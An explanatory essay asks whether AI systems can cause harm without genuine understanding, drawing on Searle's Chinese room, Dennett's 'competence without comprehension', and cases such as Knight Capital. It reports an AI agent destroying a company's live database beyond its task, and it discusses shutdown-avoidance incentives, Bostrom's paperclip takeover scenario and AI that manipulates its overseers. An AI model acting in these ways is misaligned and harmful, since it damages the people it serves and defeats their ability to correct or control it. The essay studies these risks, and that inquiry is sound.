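# Whether AI systems can be dangerous without genuine understanding

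## What "understanding" and "dangerous" mean in this question

Whether an AI system can be dangerous without genuine understanding is a question for both the philosophy of mind and AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Some writers hold that competence without understanding is enough to cause serious harm. Others reply that a system without understanding could never sustain a plan long enough to cause a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "understanding" for at least three different things, and "dangerous" for anything from a lost database to the ruin of a society.

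On 24 April 2026 an AI system deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the system was doing a routine job in a test copy and sent the delete command assuming, without checking, that only the test copy would be affected. Did it lack understanding, and if so, of what kind?

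When Crane demanded an explanation, the system produced a text that included the words "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it". That is weak evidence, since a system that is good at producing plausible text will also produce plausible confessions. Railway, the company that hosted the data and later recovered it, published Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives three diagnoses without distinguishing them. The first is that such a system often has a wrong model of the difference between a live environment and a test one. The second is that it can send a destructive command without registering that a business depends on the data. The third is that it is a "next word predictor machine". But confusing two environments is a different defect from having no sense of what is at stake, and both differ from having no mind at all, which is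 how many readers will interpret the remark about predicting words.

### Language models and agents

The remark that these systems only predict the next word accurately describes one stage of their training. To make a language model, developers first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human ratings of its answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same internal numbers that hold the network's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter on top. A language model becomes an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, when developers add software that runs some of its output as commands and puts the results into its next input.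 The model still predicts text at each step, but the whole system can search files, use websites or delete a database. Lin illustrates the difference with GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So "it only predicts the next word" is true of every step but doesn't tell us what the system can do. Lin adds that calling these models mere parrots understates the risks from unreliability, scale and misuse.

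### Three senses of understanding

Conscious understanding involves experience, or thoughts that are really about things. The philosopher John Searle made this sense famous. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he accepts that it comes in degrees. He understands stories in English fully, in French less well, in German even less and in Chinese not at all. His car and his adding machine, he argues, understand nothing at all. We say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature, but he considers this a metaphor that comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

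The definition combines two things, and a system might have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's own later summary of his argument, which says that running a program is not by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". Intentionality is the property of being about something. Some philosophers think an internal state is about a thing if it plays the right causal part in how the system deals with that thing. On that view, a machine could have thoughts about bridges without experiencing anything. Searle would disagree, because he holds that intentionality requires causal powers equal to those of a brain. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, by contrast believes that current language models understand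 language and can have experiences as people do.

Functional understanding is internal structure that lets a system predict, explain and adapt in new cases, whether or not the system has conscious experience. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the widely supported idea in the theory of knowledge that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They find three levels of this in language models. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers found an internal feature in one of Anthropic's models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. At the next level, a model keeps track of facts and how they change. At the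 highest level, a compact rule replaces many memorized cases.

Their best example of the middle level is a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without ever seeing a board or the rules. Its makers withheld every game that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in them. Researchers could work out the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that internal record so that a black disc became a white one, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one. Word-counting alone is unlikely to explain this. The result also falls far short of showing an understanding of the wider world, since an Othello board has only 64 squares and the game follows fixed rules. Late in the game, the model seemed to rely less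 on its record of the board, perhaps because simple rules of thumb then took less computation.

Functional understanding can therefore be patchy. A system may have it for one part of a task and rely on a shortcut for the next. Lin says current language models have a good deal of functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the experiential kind. Nguyen describes systems that solve research-level mathematics problems yet have asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mix of abilities that would be very odd in a person. For an agent, the most important part of functional understanding is often its world model, the internal information it uses to predict how its actions will affect its environment.

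Reflective understanding is the ability to see what matters in a situation and to question one's own goals. At PocketOS, it would have meant realizing that someone's livelihood might be on that disk, or that a password problem did not call for deleting anything, and stopping.

A chess program has functional understanding within chess, because it can work out the consequences of moves in positions that nobody has played before. There is little reason to think that it experiences the game, and Searle did not object to such machines. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes him asking who cares whether a computer that wins at chess is "totally nonconscious". The program also lacks reflective understanding, since it will play to win even if its opponent is a crying six-year-old.

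A person who recites a phrase in a language he does not know is a very different case. Searle (1965), in *What is a speech act?*, imagines an American soldier whom Italian troops have captured in the Second World War. He hopes to pass for a German officer, so he recites the only line of German he remembers from school, which comes from a poem and is about the land where the lemon trees bloom. The soldier is conscious, and his thoughts are really about the guards and his release. Of German he has next to no functional understanding: he could not answer a question or turn the sentence into a different one. Experience evidently does not bring functional understanding along with it. (The trick may work all the same, if the guards know no German. What it draws on is his understanding of the guards.)

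A demolition engineer can be as conscious as anyone and able to predict to the metre where a building will fall, but still lack reflective understanding. This is true of an engineer who never questions orders and sets the charges without asking whether the building is empty. A trainee who knows nothing about explosives but does ask has at least some reflective understanding.

Conscious understanding need not make a difference to what a system does. This follows from how Searle set up his Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read, and his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Experience may well have some function in people and animals that is hard to achieve in any other way. But that would be a discovery about brains, and the concept of conscious understanding does not guarantee it. Anyone who argues that a system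 is not dangerous because it is not conscious therefore needs a further premise.

Functional understanding shows in behaviour when a system faces an unfamiliar situation. In familiar situations, a system that has memorized the right responses does as well as one that grasps why they are right. Beckmann and Queloz mention an extreme case, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 that contains only an enormous table of inputs and outputs. A situation missing from the table would reveal the difference between this machine and a system with functional understanding. Reflective understanding would affect which goals a system pursues and when it stops. This would probably make a system safer, but it could also make it more dangerous, because a system that can question its goals can abandon good ones.

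### Three scales of harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause and by severity. The causes are misuse, in which people set out to do harm with AI; misalignment, in which a system pursues something its makers did not intend; and systemic effects, which arise from the way AI fits into an economy or a society. Severity runs from individual and local harm, through catastrophic harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, to existential harm, from which humanity never recovers its full potential. For the question about understanding, it is more useful to sort risks by how much the system has to do by itself to cause the harm.

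Local damage harms particular people or organizations and leaves the rest of the world mostly unchanged. The PocketOS deletion is an example. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that rental firms temporarily lost their customer records and bookings during an outage of more than 30 hours, and that the data was recovered two days after the incident. Grey and Segerie point to a public database of over 1,000 documented cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including car crashes and biased hiring decisions.

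In large-scale harm through human use, people supply the aim and usually much of the plan, while the system supplies speed, quantity or skill. For example, people could attack a country's financial system with AI-written malware. Such harm could be enormous, even irreversible, without the system having to keep track of a long plan.

The remaining scale is catastrophe caused by a system acting on its own. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or of humanity that is very hard or impossible to reverse. This is stricter than Grey and Segerie's "catastrophic", which allows for recovery, and looser than their "existential", because harm to one society is enough. No person is guiding events towards the outcome, so the system has to find the steps, take them in a workable order, and recover when something breaks or when people try to stop it. Searle was writing about this scale when he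 denied that superintelligent computers rising up and killing us "all by themselves" are a real danger. Hibbard answers that the danger lies in behaviour, whether or not it is conscious, and begins with the dangers of computers that drive cars and fly planes. Searle's denial does not contradict him about the cars, at least.

Systemic harms, such as people gradually losing skills they have handed over to machines, fit none of these scales well. They can occur without any single system behaving badly, so they are poor evidence about what a system must understand to do harm.

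### The sufficiency claim and the planning objection

The sufficiency claim is that a system with competence but no understanding could do serious harm. Competence is the ability to bring about a kind of result reliably. The claim does not imply that every competent system is dangerous, or that understanding would add nothing to the danger.

The planning objection is that systems without understanding cannot plan coherently enough to cause a catastrophe. It rests on the premises that a system could cause a catastrophe on its own only by following a plan that stays coherent over many steps, and that no system without understanding can follow such a plan. Nguyen reports a similar view from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who holds that current AI systems are not even as smart as a household cat, cannot plan or reason well and do not understand the world. But LeCun was describing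 the systems of the time, whereas the planning objection rules out catastrophe from any system that lacks understanding, no matter how capable.

Both claims need a specific sense of "understanding" to be definite, and the sufficiency claim also needs a scale of harm. Let *u* stand for one of the three senses and *h* for one of the three scales.

- S(*u*, *h*): some system that lacks *u* could cause harm of scale *h*.
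- P(*u*): no system that lacks *u* could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own.

The nine versions of S and three versions of P make 27 pairs. The two claims contradict each other in only three of these pairs, where *u* is the same in both claims and *h* is catastrophe caused by a system acting on its own. Both claims can be true in the other 24.

The sufficiency claim and the planning objection can both be true if they use different senses of "understanding". If a system with a detailed functional understanding of its surroundings but no experience caused a catastrophe, this would establish the sufficiency claim for conscious understanding at the largest scale. It would not refute the planning objection for functional understanding, because the system had that kind of understanding. The two can also both be true if they concern different scales of harm. The deletion at PocketOS took one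 command and one false assumption. Anyone who attributes it to a lack of functional understanding has a case of harm without such understanding, and can still maintain that an agent so mistaken about its surroundings could never carry out a plan against a whole society.

Definitions can also settle the dispute without any evidence. Nguyen distinguishes behaviourists, who identify understanding mainly with successful performance, from functionalists, who look for the right internal organization, and from those who require a connection to perception and action. In his view, disputes over whether AI systems understand often owe more to these criteria than to disagreement about the facts. By a strict behaviourist standard, anything competent at a task would understand it, so the sufficiency claim would be false by definition. If "functional understanding" just meant whatever a system needs to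 carry out a long plan, the second premise of the planning objection would be trivially true. A definition based on internal structure and new cases avoids both problems, because researchers can test for the structure separately from the success. They did this with the Othello model by changing its record of the board and checking which moves it produced.

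## Competence without comprehension

The best-known philosophical support for the sufficiency claim comes from the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, who called the idea "competence without comprehension" and credited it to both Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) quotes a critic who complained in 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one could make a "perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. The critic thought this was absurd, but Dennett thinks it is exactly right. Organisms vary, the variants that happen to do better leave more offspring, and over enough generations this produces eyes and wings without any foresight.

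When Alan Turing wrote "On Computable Numbers" in 1936, a computer was a person who did calculations, often one with a degree in mathematics. These people understood arithmetic, but Turing saw that they didn't need to. What a computer does at any moment depends only on the symbols in front of her and her state of mind, and a machine can have a list of states too. For example, a machine can add three and two on a strip of paper marked with three strokes, a blank square, and two more strokes. It moves from left to right, passing over strokes until it reaches the blank, writes a stroke there, then goes on to the end and erases the last stroke. This leaves five strokes, and none of the rules the machine followed refers to numbers.

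The man in Searle's Chinese room follows the same sort of rules. Searle stressed that the man understands no Chinese, while Dennett concluded that much skilled work never required understanding.

### The cuckoo in the nest

Dennett repeatedly discussed the cuckoo. A female cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The chick, blind and naked, usually hatches before the warbler's own young. When an egg presses against its back, it braces its legs against the side of the nest, climbs backwards and tips the egg over the rim. It repeats this until it is alone in the nest, and the foster parents then feed only the cuckoo.

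Cuckoo chicks shove their rivals out of the nest because fewer rivals means more food, but neither the chick nor anything else ever had that reason in mind. Some ancestral chicks presumably inherited a slightly stronger tendency to shove. They ate more, survived more often and passed the tendency on, and after many generations the behaviour came to look planned. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, meaning one that explains why a behaviour exists even though no mind represents it.

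In *Learning and Labeling*, Dennett (1993) borrows a distinction from the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith between knowledge in a system and knowledge to the system. The "wisdom" that leads a cuckoo chick to push eggs out of the nest is in its wiring, but the chick cannot consult it, use it for anything else or notice when it no longer applies. If touch alone triggers this behavior, a chick in a nest full of pebbles would push out the pebbles.

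Nobody knows whether a day-old cuckoo feels anything, so it is poor evidence about conscious understanding. It clearly lacks reflective understanding, and it also lacks functional understanding of what matters here, the connection between eggs, rivals and food. Such understanding is close to what Dennett means by comprehension, which is having the reason for a behavior available to think about and use. Dennett's standard is stricter, however. A polar bear has elaborate skills for dealing with snow, but Dennett denies that it can consider its own concept of snow, because it has no language. By the definition of functional understanding used here, the bear may well understand a lot about snow. Some of Dennett's examples of missing comprehension are therefore not examples of missing functional understanding.

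### The argument in premises

Dennett was mostly writing about minds and how they evolved. His idea nevertheless supplies the crucial premise of an argument for the sufficiency claim:

1. How much harm a system does depends on its effects, whatever goes on inside it.
2. Given access and opportunity, a system can have those effects if it is competent at producing them.
3. Competence at producing some seriously harmful effects can exist without comprehension.
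4. Therefore, a system without comprehension could do serious harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The premise about effects is hard to deny for physical and financial harm, though an insult may hurt more from someone who means it. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls comprehension "almost always optional" across the living world, and recommends that scientists who study animals assume its absence until they have evidence for it. This broad generalization allows exceptions and doesn't show whether any particular harmful competence is one of them, so the premise needs supporting cases.

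### A virus, evolution and a trading program

A virus is a set of genes in a protein coat. It has no nervous system, and outside a cell it does nothing. If a protein on its surface fits a molecule on the surface of a cell, the cell takes the virus in, and the cell's machinery uses the viral genes to build more viruses. The influenza virus of 1918 had little competence beyond this and no understanding in any of the three senses, yet it killed tens of millions of people.

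This also matters for the planning objection. If "system" included viruses, a single pandemic would refute P(*u*) for every kind of understanding. People who hold P must therefore mean only AI systems, and they need to explain how those differ from viruses. They could say that a virus needs no plan because human bodies supply everything it needs and nobody can switch those bodies off, whereas an AI system runs on machines that people own and can unplug, so it would need a plan to get around them. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the present circumstances of AI systems, which could change.

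Evolution also does harm without understanding anything. A course of antibiotics kills most of the bacteria in a patient, but a few may carry a mutation that lets them survive. These multiply and spread, and the drug fails in the next patient, even though the chemists who made it understood a good deal about bacteria. Kerr (2017) quotes a passage from Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps* that describes natural selection as "famously competent" but without even "a shred of comprehension".

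Coping with new cases is one sign of functional understanding, but a population of bacteria can cope with a new drug without predicting anything. The population is large and varied enough that a few bacteria survive even though most die. Success in an unfamiliar situation is therefore good evidence of functional understanding only when the system didn't succeed by trying nearly everything.

Unlike the previous two examples, Knight Capital's order router was a machine built for a purpose. Knight was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and its router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the router built up positions that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, explains the failure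 in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. This code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

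When orders with the flag reached that server, they activated Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending small orders no matter how many shares it had traded. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the 212 orders were filled, but this information never reached the router. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

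The router was extremely good at getting orders executed, but it did the job it was built for very badly. "Competence" in premise 2 therefore has to mean competence at producing the harmful effect, which may be only part of what the designers wanted. Unlike the virus's, the router's lack of understanding contributed to the harm. A virus would be no less deadly if it understood epidemiology, whereas a working counter would have stopped the router's orders. The missing counter was a tiny piece of functional understanding, an internal record of what the program's own actions had achieved. The loss was still local damage, even though the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than ten per cent.

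### Narrow, tuned and brittle

None of these cases closely resembles the AI systems that people worry about, because each competence is narrow and something else produced it. Natural selection adapted the cuckoo to the warbler's nest over many generations, and programmers who understood share trading wrote the router. A critic could argue that competence without comprehension always comes from an outside source like these, and that a system without comprehension would therefore be incompetent at any task for which nothing had prepared it.

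But the origin of a competence doesn't affect how much harm it can do, and AI systems are also tuned, through training. Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, attributes the recent successes of AI to using computing power to extract useful patterns, without trying to make the machines understand what they were doing. A narrow competence limits the kinds of harm a system can do more than the amount, as with Knight's router, which could only trade.

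The objection does show that blind tuning works best where failures do little damage. Bacteria can lose almost the whole population and still succeed, but an AI system working against a society couldn't fail a million times without anybody noticing. Either the trial and error would have to happen somewhere safe, such as during training, or the system would need a substitute for it, most obviously foresight.

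Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give a reason to expect competence without understanding to fail when conditions change. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, they argue that people have a concept of understanding because it helps them identify robust competence, which persists in unfamiliar conditions. Someone who understands a subject has this competence because they have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other, which a student who has only memorized the answers lacks.

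They connect this to the theory of information. Suppose someone has to report every hour whether it is raining, which takes 24 letters a day. If she discovers that a cold front always brings six hours of rain, she can report the hour when the rain starts and any exceptions. In general, let *L(D)* be the length of some data in bits, *L(M)* the length of a model, and *L(D|M)* the length of what remains to be recorded once one has the model. The model compresses the data if

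*L(M)* + *L(D|M)* < *L(D)*.

A model can pass a test on past data by exploiting coincidences in that data. It would look competent until the coincidences stopped, and could then be useless on new data.

Brittleness protects people only if the system stops when it fails. When conditions changed, Knight's router failed by trading without a limit.

Queloz and Beckmann also accept that robust competence can come from things other than understanding. Achilles is formidable in battle mainly because of his strength, speed and reflexes, and less because of any model of combat. Their argument therefore doesn't imply that every lasting danger requires understanding. It is stronger for tasks where reflexes are little help, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault or choosing how to intervene in a new situation. A long plan against people who resist it would contain many such tasks, so the argument supports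 the functional version of the planning objection.

### How much is "without"?

Dennett's own account of comprehension complicates the phrase "competence without comprehension", because he held that comprehension comes in degrees and is built out of competences. Our cells contain trillions of protein machines that copy, proofread and cut, and none of them understands anything. He asked why comprehension should be the one exception if evolution can build every other ability of living things from parts that lack it. He called people who resist this idea "mind creationists" and named Searle as one of them. He added that as a machine's competence grows, the claim that it has no comprehension at all "sounds less and less persuasive".

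His *Comment to Clatterbuck* describes some of the steps in between. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things out and repeat what the environment rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, test their options on an inner model before they act. Real animals often fall between the two. A rat may permanently avoid a food that made it ill once, because its brain readily links sickness to smell. It behaves as if it had quickly updated a model of what is poisonous. But experimenters can easily trick it with the wrong smell, and Dennett describes the mechanism as a simple substitute for a more comprehending model.

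Premise 3 is secure for a virus but much less so for an AI agent that writes software. Evidence from viruses is not enough to establish it for such agents, which is the harder task. This would not move Searle, who holds that no amount of competence adds up to conscious understanding. If "understanding" is meant in that conscious sense, "without" can still mean "entirely without".

When "understanding" is meant in the functional sense, the best way to improve the question is to ask what a system must understand, and how well, to cause a particular harm. The agent at PocketOS could write working commands but was wrong about which data they would affect, so neither "it understood" nor "it didn't understand" describes the case well.

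### Clueless machines and agents without intelligence

In his 2015 essay, Dennett argues that the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He compares the story of machines outwitting us and taking over to an urban legend. Each step towards ceding authority makes sense at the time. A calculator is faster than a pencil, a satnav is better at finding routes than its owner, and a doctor who overrules a more reliable diagnostic program risks a lawsuit. But people tend to credit such machines with more understanding than they have, as they did with the early chatbot Eliza. They then trust the machines with tasks the designers never intended, while their own skills decline.

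Dennett's machines do damage because they are not good enough at what people have put them in charge of, whereas the system in the numbered argument does damage because it is good at something. Knight's loss required both causes, since its program was very fast and had permission to trade with no overall limit. Dennett's warning also depends less on the absence of understanding than the word "clueless" suggests. A program with an excellent functional understanding of heart disease would still be a hazard if a hospital let it set the budget.

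WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?* reports that in 2017 Dennett still thought the risk was that we would depend on machines, not that they would rule us. He later became more alarmed, partly about "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. The headline of Carter's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI could signal the end of human civilization.

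The philosopher Luciano Floridi takes a similar view of AI but does not treat comprehension as a matter of degree. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) argues that, with AI, acting successfully no longer requires understanding. Floridi insists that language models do not think, reason or understand, but he counts ChatGPT as a new form of agency because it improved through feedback. A sea wave also affects the world, but it cannot learn to do so better.

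Floridi illustrates his thesis with a simple riddle. When he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, ChatGPT gave a foolish answer. He noted that such errors were already disappearing, and this one is very weak evidence about the systems of 2026. Any argument from mistakes to a lack of understanding gets weaker as the mistakes become rarer. Floridi also argues that language models work on the form of texts and not on their meaning. No performance, however good, could count against that, but then his thesis is mostly about something like conscious understanding, and it leaves open how much functional understanding successful agents need. He still holds the thesis. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI systems that have significant consequences "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

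Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that agency and intelligence can be separated so cleanly. It divides agency into seven capacities, including representing the environment, forming expectations, planning and learning, and a system can have each to a different degree. A sponge larva that swims towards the light has several of them to a small degree. An agent learns when it detects a gap between what it expected and what happened, and Chai and Railton think intelligence in nature evolved together with this kind of agency. Knight's router had no expectation about how many shares it should end up with, so it could not detect such a gap that morning. If Chai and Railton are right, an agent can act without functional understanding only up to a point, and it reaches that point sooner when its environment is full of surprises.

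Lin recommends that people ask which tasks a language model can reliably perform, rather than whether it has a mind. To judge how dangerous the model is, they also need to know what it must understand to perform each task. Flattering a lonely person into handing over his savings may take very little understanding, while keeping a plan hidden from a suspicious government for a year may take a great deal. The general question about competence and comprehension therefore becomes a narrower one about which harmful competences can exist without which kinds of understanding.

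## Whether a dangerous machine needs real beliefs and desires

Searle holds that no amount of competence gives a computer conscious understanding, a view that rests on his Chinese room thought experiment. In 2014 he argued from this view that a computer has no motives of its own, so it will never turn on us by itself. His argument amounts to the planning objection applied to conscious understanding, though it appeals to motives rather than planning.

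### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program says no. The story never mentions this, but the program contains general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle tests the claim by imagining that he does the program's work himself:

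1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and is not even sure he could tell it from Japanese.
2. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can recognize the symbols only by their shapes.
3. He receives a third batch, with rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which.
4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and what he hands back answers.
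5. He gets so good at this that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.
6. He has everything that a computer has when it runs this program. Running the program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. The mathematician Häggström (2016), in *Can a robot be conscious?*, compares this to a case of multiple personality. An English-speaking Searle says he doesn't understand Chinese, while a Chinese-speaking Searle in the same body says he does, and Häggström sees no reason to believe only the first.

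The dispute about danger doesn't depend on whether the Chinese room argument is right, because the argument grants that a machine could behave as if it understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a forerunner from 1948, Turing's "paper machine", in which a person follows written instructions for choosing chess moves and need not know that chess exists. If the instructions are good enough, the person will still beat their opponent.

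### Searle's argument against Bostrom

Searle's 2014 essay reviewed *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. Searle accepted that consciousness makes no difference to whether a computer can fly a plane. But if we fear a malicious superintelligence, he wrote, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real". His argument has three premises:

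1. A superintelligent computer would be a danger by itself only if it set out to destroy us from malicious motives of its own.
2. Only a conscious system has real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious, because running a program is not enough for consciousness.
4. Therefore, superintelligent computers are not a danger by themselves.

The words "by themselves" matter, since Searle found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person had programmed to kill everyone in sight.

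Premise 3 goes further than the original thought experiment, which was about understanding Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support Searle's later move from understanding to consciousness. The review gave a further reason, which the New Savanna blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length. A person who adds two and two is doing addition regardless of what anyone else thinks. In a pocket calculator, only the changes in electrical state are independent of what people think, and they count as addition only because conscious people interpret them that way. Searle likewise held that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of anything.

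Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion applies only to machines whose sole basis for having a mind would be the program they run. Searle allowed that an artificial brain made of some other material might produce consciousness, provided it duplicated the causal powers of a real one, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without muscle tissue. Such a machine could be as malicious as any person.

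### Z-beliefs and z-desires

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and uses one of Searle's concessions against premise 1. Searle told an interviewer, Almond (2009), that a machine with no mental life could in principle act just as a person does. Suppose engineers copy a person's brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce everything she would do. If Searle is right, the copy has no beliefs or desires. But something inside it must affect its behavior in the same way that her beliefs and desires affect hers, or it would behave differently.

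Häggström calls these internal structures z-beliefs and z-desires. The "z" stands for "zombie", the philosophers' word for a being that acts like a person but experiences nothing. The woman might come to want Manchester United to win the league, or want to wipe out humanity. Her copy could therefore form a z-desire for either and would act on it just as she would.

Copying a brain is speculative, so Häggström also gives an example that already exists. A chess program looks ahead along many lines of play and scores the position at the end of each. The scoring formula contains adjustable numbers, which the program tunes by playing fast games against versions of itself and keeping the values that win. This tuning may give high scores to positions that combine a certain pawn structure with two rooks on the c-file, one of the columns of the board. The program will then tend to move both rooks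 there, though no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire to double its rooks, which affects its opponent's game whether or not it is a real desire.

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which wipes out humanity because people would get in the way. Häggström asks why such a machine couldn't form a z-desire to get rid of us if a chess program can form an unplanned z-desire about rooks.

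This is a good answer to Searle, but the chess program arrives at its z-desire by trial and error, which a machine working against a whole society could not rely on. Such a machine would have to work out from a model of the world that people were an obstacle and what to do about them, which takes functional understanding. Häggström's reply therefore defeats the planning objection when "understanding" means conscious understanding, but not when it means functional understanding.

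Searle might object that a z-desire, like the calculator's addition, exists only in an observer's interpretation and so cannot cause anything. But by his own account the electrical changes in the machine are real whether or not anyone observes them, and those changes move the rooks. He also insisted that simulation is not duplication, and told Almond that nobody needs an umbrella when a computer simulates a rainstorm. A simulated storm produces numbers instead of water, but a simulated chess player produces moves, just as a real one does. An AI agent is like the chess player in this respect, because a command to delete a database has the same effect whether a person or a program sends it.

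### Danger without malice

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, replied to Searle in 2015 with *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. The reply points to a footnote in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom had already addressed whether a machine could have "true intentionality". Bostrom thinks that it could, but that the question "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book".

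To show why, MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight under Deep Blue's control will crush him if he loses. He would care how good Deep Blue was at winning, and hearing that it was not really playing would not comfort him. MIRI also compares a powerful but indifferent machine to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them. Hibbard adds dangers specific to AI, such as a computer that learns to modify the people whose approval guides its actions. Floridi, whose book Searle criticized in the same review, also rejected the emphasis on minds. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything, but said the pressing problem was what our surroundings increasingly enable them to achieve.

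These replies establish that malice is unnecessary for some kinds of harm, but say little about how a machine without malice comes to choose a harmful action. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, spell this out. Let *V(a)* be the average score that a system can expect, under some scoring rule and some model of its environment, if it takes action *a* now and then continues in a fixed way. The rule favours *a* over an alternative *b* when

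*V(a)* > *V(b)*.

A rule that chooses actions by comparing their scores doesn't need hatred to favour avoiding a shutdown. It may do so if a shutdown would lower the score, because staying switched on is useful for the task. If the task is finished, or the rule gives enough weight to authorized interruptions, it may favour accepting the shutdown.

Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that some mechanisms of dangerous behaviour don't require malevolence. They caution that a trained system need not maximize the score its makers used in training, and that an incentive in an idealized model doesn't show that a real system will act on it, let alone succeed. Their analysis removes a condition that Searle thought necessary for a catastrophe, but doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

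### What counts as a real desire

Many philosophers would also reject premise 2, that real motives require consciousness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them allow language agents to have both. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, for example, a system desires something if it is inclined to act in ways that would probably bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. It believes something if it is inclined to act in ways that would probably satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true. Neither definition mentions experience, so by this standard the chess program could have a real desire to double its rooks without being conscious.

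Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so one action can fit several combinations of the two. An agent that deletes a company's live database might want to destroy the data. Or it might want to tidy up a test copy and believe it is working in one, as the PocketOS agent apparently did. The damage is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ, because better information would have stopped the second agent and helped the first.

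For this reason, Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active inside a system. The concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. A system that believes a war has broken out is also very different from one that has war as its goal. Chalmers proposes to study "generalized propositional attitudes", which include a system's goals and its models of the world, whether or not it has a mind. Even a thermostat plausibly has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly finds some grounds for crediting language models with beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, but urges greater caution about consciousness.

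Searle would call all this metaphor, as he did when people said that a thermostat perceives the temperature. He is free to reserve the word "desire" for conscious beings, but then premise 2 is true and premise 1 is false, because a z-desire to wipe out humanity would be just as deadly. If the word also covers z-desires, premise 1 becomes more plausible but premise 2 is false. The argument seems to work only if "motive" changes its meaning between the premises.

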